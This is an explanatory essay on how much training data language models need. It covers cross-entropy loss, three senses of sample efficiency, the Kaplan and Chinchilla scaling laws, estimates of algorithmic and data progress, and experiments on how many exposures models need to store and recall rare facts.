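# How much data language models need, and how far what they learn carries over

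## What pretraining is and what sample efficiency means

A large language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Current models have from about a billion to more than a trillion of them. The parameters start out random. Training runs the model over text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of this process. It uses trillions of words of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, many thousands of times what a person reads or hears while growing up.

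Researchers interpret that gap differently. Some see it as a practical requirement that developers can meet. Others take it as evidence that people learn by a different and better method, which machines will need too. They disagree partly because "needs a lot of data" can mean several things, and a model that does badly by one meaning may do well by another.

### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. On average, it is somewhat shorter than an English word.

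Take the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. After "She put the kettle on the", a model partway through its training computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The figures might look like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| stove | 0.50 |
| table | 0.20 |
| counter | 0.10 |
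| hob | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.15 |

The text has "stove". The cross-entropy loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69

If the sentence had ended in "hob", the loss would have been −ln(0.05), about 3.0. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confidence in a wrong token produces a large loss.

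The loss also fixes the direction of the correction. Its derivative with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the true one. For "stove" that is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, and for "table" it is 0.20. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the score of "stove" and lowering the others, "table" most of all. The model computes its scores from its parameters, so the training program works backwards through the network to find how the loss changes with each parameter θ, and moves each one a small step against that slope:

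θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∂loss/∂θ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If we could change the scores directly, with η at 0.1, the probability of "stove" would rise from 0.500 to about 0.515 and the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.66. One sentence changes very little, but the parameters behind this prediction are also used in predictions about saucepans and campfires, so those predictions also change and may improve or worsen.

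In practice, each step averages the correction over millions of tokens. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes batches of 4,096 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, which comes to about 16.8 million tokens per step and some 420,000 steps over the run's 7.1 trillion tokens. The average loss ended at roughly 1.7, which is what a model would score by giving the true token a probability of 0.18 every time. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 250,000 would score 12.4. AMD's figure of 1.7 is the loss on the text the model was training on. For comparisons, researchers prefer the loss on held-out text, which the model has never seen, and "loss" without qualification usually means held-out loss.

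The objective contains no separate term for grammar, facts or reasoning. A model learns these to the extent that they improve its predictions. For example, expecting a noun after "on the" takes some grammar, and preferring "stove" to "roof" takes some knowledge of kitchens. When training ends, the model no longer has access to the text and retains only what is stored in its parameters. Anthropic writes in its notice on model training that models "do not store text like a database".

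### From pretraining to post-training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the sequence in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens. In the next stage, which developers call mid-training, the team kept the same next-token objective and trained the model on about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully chosen text. During this stage, the longest passage the model could take in at once grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

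Up to this point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, since questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training is everything developers then do to the parameters to make the model answer questions and carry out tasks. One main method, supervised fine-tuning, is next-token prediction again, on demonstrations of good answers. The other, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt a task itself. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more probable. In a common version, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

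Both developers trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, search or tool use, then combined them. The K2 team merged the specialists' parameters, then did another round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions, a method called distillation.

The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model made over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes this kind of training as a way of manufacturing data, in which computing power is used to find attempts that pass the check and the model then learns to predict them. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on earlier training having made the model able to succeed at least occasionally. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts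 still produces some successes to reinforce, but if it never succeeds, every attempt gets the same score and the update has no attempt to favour over the others.

### How many tokens current models read

Like the reports above, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), the Korean developer Motif's *Motif 3* (2026), and NVIDIA's page for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model (2026) give the size of each model's pretraining corpus.

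| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2026 | over 20 | NVIDIA |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | about 12.5 | *Motif 3* |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | 7.1 | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 2026 | 15.1 | *K2-Horizon* |
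| K2-Horizon, four mid-sized models | 2026 | 22 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon, 0.9 billion parameters | 2026 | 5.0 | *K2-Horizon* |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

These numbers are not directly comparable because each developer counts with its own vocabulary, and a smaller vocabulary cuts the same text into more pieces. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries, while the others in the family have 250,000, and the team had to lengthen the smallest model's training passages to compensate. Motif's vocabulary includes single tokens that span several words, which cuts text into fewer pieces.

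Token counts can include text that people did not write. About 10 trillion of the K2-Horizon tokens are synthetic, meaning that models or programs produced them. Developers increasingly generate text this way because the supply of human writing is limited. The corpora also overlap. Roughly 70 percent of Motif 3's corpus comes from collections that NVIDIA released, and AMD used some of the same collections, so the rows of the table are not entirely separate experiments.

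OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta publish no such figure for their leading models, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers to file a summary of their training content, on a form that offers three size bands for text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the top band, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and so does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Kieran Maynard compared eleven filings in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark in the same band, along with an open model with three billion parameters. The band has no upper limit and covers all training text, including text used in post-training, so a filing establishes only a minimum for the total.

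California's disclosure law has produced even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives "trillions of tokens" across text, images, audio and video. Anthropic's equivalent gives "billions", which Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, judges too low by a factor of ten thousand to a million. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, lists 46 models in its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, for which it believes European law requires a summary but could find none. Patel, an outsider, estimates that frontier corpora contain between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the filings cannot narrow that range.

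### Three senses of sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The term means little unless we specify both that level and the learner's starting point.

From-scratch sample efficiency is about how much data a learner needs when it starts with nothing, as a child does when learning a first language. A language model starts with random parameters, and its data is the whole pretraining corpus, which for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 33 trillion tokens. By this measure, current models are much less efficient than people, though how much less depends on what counts as a person's data.

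Marginal sample efficiency is how little data a learner that already has many skills needs to learn one more. A programmer who knows Python can pick up a second language from a manual and a few weeks of practice. Patel argues that models are poor at this too. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas model developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each new skill to write examples, marking schemes and explanations.

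Developers do hire experts to produce training data, but this is weak evidence about how much data a model needs. A developer buys data for as long as more of it improves the product, so buying the work of a hundred experts does not show that the work of ten would have been too little. Totals for post-training have a similar weakness. The K2 team's final fine-tuning of its largest model used 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the pretraining count, but those tokens served many skills. Measuring marginal efficiency requires an experiment that varies the number of examples for one skill and measures where performance levels off.

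In-context learning involves no training. The model learns from material in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If a user tells a current model that in an invented language the plural of *tol* is *tolka* and the plural of *mirn* is *mirnka*, then asks for the plural of *besh*, it will answer *beshka*. The model picks up the pattern from two examples, without any change to its parameters. The next conversation starts without those examples unless someone supplies them again.

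So a single model can need trillions of tokens to learn from scratch but only two examples to learn a task in context. Two examples are enough because the model acquired the idea of a plural and the habit of continuing a pattern during pretraining. Evidence about one sense of sample efficiency therefore tells us little about another. The size of a corpus does not show that the trained model learns slowly, nor does quick learning from a prompt show that pretraining used data efficiently. Comparisons with people also depend on which sense is meant, since an adult learning a card game is far more like a pretrained model reading a prompt than like a network with random parameters.

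### How far learning carries

How much data a model needs also depends on how much each piece of data helps it with other subjects. Transfer is improvement in one domain that results from training on another. To detect it, a researcher might take two copies of a model, train one further on program code, and test both on legal reasoning. If the copy trained on extra code does better, there has been transfer from code to law. That copy could also do worse, because training on code changes the same parameters the model uses for law.

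A task is out of distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. Suppose a model has practised addition only on three-digit numbers. A sum about apples is new if the examples were about pears, but the change doesn't affect the addition. A sum with twelve-digit numbers is out of distribution because it needs longer chains of carrying than any example contained. Whether a task is out of distribution depends on the particular training data, so when a model's corpus is undisclosed, an outsider often cannot tell whether a question was new or whether the training text contained something close to it.

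A harder case is expert intuition, which means fast, reliable judgement in a field without explicit derivation. A strong chess player sees at a glance which move deserves attention, and an experienced mathematician suspects that a claim is false before finding the counterexample. A language model can always answer at once without writing out any steps, so the open question is whether its answers are reliable, especially on problems unlike those it trained on.

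This leaves three questions. How much data does a model need to reach a given level of ability, and how far can better techniques reduce that amount? How far does what it learns carry beyond its training data? Will larger versions of present methods be enough, or must the method of learning change? The answers depend on one another. Patel, who thinks human learning follows a different curve, grants that the inefficiency may hardly matter for common office work, because a developer can train a model for those tasks directly and spread the cost over billions of sessions. That argument is harder to make for work that nobody could have prepared training data for. For such work, a model has to rely on transfer, on what it can pick up from the prompt, or on some way of learning that it does not yet have.

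## How prediction error falls as data grows

Developers can predict fairly well how far more text will lower a model's loss before they pay for the full training run. They train a set of smaller models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and it takes its usual name, the Chinchilla law, from the model they trained to test it:

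L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She put the kettle on the", for example, the next word could be "stove" or "hob", and no amount of training data would make it certain which. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to training on only D tokens. Multiplying the data by ten divides B/D^β by 10^β, whatever the starting point, and doesn't change the other two terms. Theorists often attribute this pattern to the text itself, which has a few common regularities and a great many rare ones.

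*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the size term for a model with a billion parameters is fixed at 0.357, and only the data term changes as the data grows.

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
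| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.328 | 0.203 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 2.240 | 0.087 |
| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 2.203 | 0.038 |

Each tenfold increase in training text lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. Halving the data term, the part of the loss that more text can remove, takes about 6.7 times as much text. With unlimited text, this model's loss would level off at 2.174, and only a larger model could go lower.

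### Why two teams gave different advice

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND in total. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal choice is the combination of model size and amount of text that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

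Early advice was to use additional compute mainly for larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. Nearly all were transformers, the network design behind most current language models. When model size was not the limiting factor, doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6 percent. Larger models also reached any given loss with fewer tokens. The researchers concluded that, for training compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. The large models that followed were trained on too little text by later standards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's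 Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. They followed models of fixed size through training and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear minimum in the loss. Finally, they fitted the formula above. All three methods indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice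 exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which was the same for short and long runs and made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Later work suggests other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, note that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can use and make up a large share of the total in small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law with Kaplan's counting method and model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for model size, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets. They removed the discrepancy by counting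 the last layer's computation, correcting the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and adjusting the optimizer settings to suit each model size. They found that correcting the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, was not essential.

The Chinchilla paper had an error in its fitted formula, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The paper's other two methods gave about 20, close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The refitted formula gives about 20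 tokens per parameter, matching the other methods.

That rule has held up well under a range of changes to the original analysis, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). The constants are less reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that choices about the training setup and fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions.

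Developers now routinely train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A small model trained on more text than the ratio recommends takes more compute to train than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but less each time it is used. The smallest K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on about 5,600 tokens per parameter.

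### How much data a larger model can save

The formula also limits how far size can replace data. Start from the compute-optimal point, then make the model 1 percent larger and the corpus 1 percent smaller, which leaves the cost almost unchanged. The size term falls by about α percent of its value, and the data term rises by about β percent of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel, since otherwise a different split would give a lower loss:

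αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit. Its size term disappears, so a smaller corpus D′ gives the same loss when its data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants E, A and B and the budget drop out, so only the two exponents matter. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to models of up to 600 million parameters on a newer corpus, and the table includes its exponents as a third set.

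| Constants | α | β | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |

The exponents differ a good deal, but the answer stays between about 6 and 13, even at the ends of the 95 percent intervals that Qin and colleagues report. Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, using a factor of about 10, to dispute the idea that people need less text than models simply because brains are larger.

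The factor applies only to a model that starts at the compute-optimal point, and leading models probably don't. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate that these models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Much of that text makes up for the models' small size, so a larger model could do without it. For a model trained at 100 times the optimal ratio, the same algebra gives a data saving of 140 to 330 times, depending on the constants. That is far more than Patel's factor of 10, but less than the advantage he claims for people, which is a factor of thousands to millions.

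All of these figures assume a single training recipe and that the model sees each token once. A better learning method would have different constants, and rereading the same text can also extract more from it. The calculation also extrapolates from models with at most about 16 billion parameters to infinitely large ones. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70 percent above those of models with similar budgets. All five were large models trained on very little text, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. If those losses are typical of such models, the true saving is smaller than the formula implies. More generally, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that laws fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters are worse at predicting loss at other ratios.

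The plain sum in the formula may also be wrong. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss more than the sum predicts, so they raised the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power k. On their training runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of the largest models from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On another team's runs, the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. The algebra above still holds because k cancels, but α and β have to be fitted again.

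### When a small fall in loss matters

A fall of 0.04 can matter even when the loss is about 2, because most of that 2 is E, which no model can remove. The loss is also an average over all tokens, and a particular skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on carrying a digit correctly, and training raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens drops by about 2.2, but the average over the whole text drops by only 0.0022.

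Small improvements at each step can make a large difference on long tasks. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.95, it gets all 50 right about 8 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.99, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time, although the loss per step is only 0.04 lower.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training objective, in which the model predicts the next token with some of its input masked. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. Two of the eight measures did not improve. The BoolQ gain may overstate the method's benefit, since a weak model's score on yes-or-no questions can shift just because it starts to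 favour one answer.

A lower loss doesn't help with a task if the improvement comes from text unrelated to the task. A model can get better at predicting web-page boilerplate or the spelling of rare names without getting better at science questions. *ArchSpace* (2026) compared training recipes for models of about a billion parameters. Every run finished within 1 percent of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best task scores. Differences that small are a poor guide for choosing between recipes. Losses on different texts are not comparable, because some text is inherently easier to predict, so studies that vary the training corpus usually compare task scores instead.

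### Whether the curve has moved

Better methods could lower the whole curve, or they could make it steeper, so that each increase in scale reduces error more. Most studies look for such changes by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated over nine years, that is a 22,000-fold reduction in compute. They still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to greater scale. For the step from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they attributed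 81 percent to larger models and more data, about 17 percent to data efficiency and 2 percent to parameter efficiency. The 17 percent is the figure relevant to learning from less data, but it combines the effects of cleaner corpora and better learning algorithms, which the method cannot separate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

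The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which suggests that their loss falls more steeply as compute grows. Extending that trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 3,360 in total. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the switch from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's another 3.7, which together make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from one invention, the transformer, whose advantage increased with compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the point of comparison. In their example, the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all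 relative to ordinary transformers.

This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on the training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data has contributed far more than most changes to the algorithms. Patel and Han tested that idea by choosing a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then training models on combinations of the two. At their largest budget, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

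Patel and Han's result is the most direct comparison of data with methods, but it also comes from small models. Their largest training budget was more than 50,000 times smaller than Gopher's, so recipe changes that help mainly at scale would hardly show up. They also point out that much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large training runs stable, which their measure does not capture. They tested models on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favour text collections filtered for clear prose.

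Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews estimates of the overall pace that range from 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year. Its author's best guess is 10 times, including post-training, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times.

These are savings in compute, and the savings in data are smaller. If a new recipe keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the model and the text shrink by about the same factor, which is roughly the square root of the compute saving. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold compute saving from six years of better recipes then corresponds to about 1.9 times less text, and their 12.0-fold saving from better data to about 3.5 times less.

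## How many examples a fact or a skill needs

Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a particular rare fact. To find out how many examples a model needs to learn a fact, researchers invent facts, choose how often each appears in the training text, and test the model on them afterwards.

### Invented facts and storage capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The values are random, so a model can't work them out and has to store them. One person's details come to about 47.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, then used the loss on the names and values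 to calculate how many bits each had stored.

The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Appearances in any wording count, so a single pass through a corpus can expose a model to a famous fact thousands of times and to an obscure fact only once. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A large model that doesn't know an obscure fact may therefore still have room to store it.

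Filling a model to capacity takes 1,000 exposures per fact, but a model with room to spare can learn a fact in fewer. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted similar biographies of 20,000 people into web pages, for a total of a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. At 47.6 bits per person, the biographies contain about a million bits, far less than a model with 42 million parameters can hold. The model rarely learned facts it saw eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20 percent to 80 percent as exposures increased from about 10 to about 100.

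Lu and Zhang also trained the same model with a less precise, 4-bit number format. The loss on ordinary web text rose by only 2 percent, but the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Two training runs can therefore have almost the same loss but differ considerably in how many rare facts the models learn.

The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on the rest of the training text. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training tokens described other random people, most of whom never appeared twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without this filler. With 300 exposures, it stored 3 times less. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce what the model stored. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a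 2-fold loss, which suggests that a model can learn which sources are worth storing if they are marked.

### Memorising and generalising

Even invented biographies share sentence patterns that a model can learn. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed these patterns by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 strings. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

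Measured capacity depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter. Capacity estimates are therefore accurate to within a factor of a few.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new ones. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to use patterns that many passages share. Today's large models are far past that point. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so even at 3.6 bits per parameter it has room for less than a tenth of a bit per token.

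Repetition helps with memorising much more than with generalising. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to produce the address of the web page that matched a search query. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that saw each pair of query and page 16 times ranked the right page first for 67.4 percent of those pairs, compared with 64.3 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters that saw each pair twice. But on new queries, the extra repetition lowered the small model's score from 17.9 to 14.5 percent, while the large model scored 22.1 percent.

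### Rare facts in ordinary text

Earlier studies of real text had found that models do badly on rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the people, places or things in a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images and text together. For each equal gain in performance on a concept, these models needed to see it several times more often.

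Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared four model designs by training each on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and two were newer alternatives, xLSTM and Mamba2. Each design had a small version with about 200 million parameters and a medium one with about 400 million. The researchers counted a fact as present whenever its two entities appeared in the same sentence, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

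On facts that appeared at least 1,024 times, all the models scored between 79 and 89 percent, and the larger ones had no consistent advantage. On rarer facts, the small models scored 26 to 29 percent and the medium ones 29 to 33 percent. Christoph and colleagues summarised the results with a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x appearances:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Here α measures how quickly a model learns from additional appearances of a fact. It ranged from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 to 0.120 for the medium LLaMA. On these curves, the medium GPT-2, with an α of 0.098, needs about 280 appearances to match what the medium LLaMA learns from 100. The curve fits frequent facts poorly. It predicts a 62 percent chance that the medium LLaMA answers correctly after 1,000 appearances, but the model answered 85 percent of the questions about the most frequent facts correctly.

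The ranking of designs may not hold for real facts either. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 models stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA models after 100 exposures. But their facts were random, whereas a model can sometimes guess a fact about a real company or city from related facts, especially when it can choose from a list of answers.

Newer tests still find that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, an open model with a public training corpus, and found that accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship across languages and at six points during training.

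Leading developers don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appeared. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used obscurity as a substitute for frequency, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. Some of the hardest ask for a little-cited computer scientist's research field and a real paper, system or other detail linked to that person. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although small models have improved rapidly on tests of reasoning. Li argues that better training can compress a reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary date or name needs the same number of bits in any model.

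Li removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This exaggerates the effect of size on accuracy, but it doesn't explain why models of a given size have not improved over time.

A wrong answer can also mean that a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the missing fact and asking it to supply the fact, and recall by asking about the fact directly in several ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, they failed on 11 to 12 percent.

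Rare facts were much harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-viewed fifth and 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. So earlier studies probably treated some failures to recall as failures to learn. But even a little-read Wikipedia page is a prominent source, and other sites may repeat its contents. Li's hardest questions are about facts with far less coverage, and even the model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer them reliably.

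### Skills learned in order of frequency

Rare items take a lot of data to learn, which may also explain why loss follows a power law, the kind of curve described in the previous section. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that everything a model learns comes in separate units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a method of addition, or how to continue a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They also assume that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law, much as word frequencies do under Zipf's law, where the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

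A toy case shows how this works. Suppose each training example uses exactly one skill, and skill number k appears in a fraction 0.608/k² of the examples. (The constant makes the fractions add up to 1.) The model learns a skill once it has seen 100 examples of it. An example adds 1 to the loss if the model lacks the skill and nothing if it has it. With D training examples, the model learns every skill for which

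D × 0.608/k² ≥ 100

| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 16,450 | 10 | 0.058 |
| 1.645 million | 100 | 0.0060 |
| 164.5 million | 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the loss by about a factor of ten, so the loss falls as D^(−0.5), where D is the amount of data. The model learns each skill all at once, and the smooth curve is the sum of many such sudden drops in loss.

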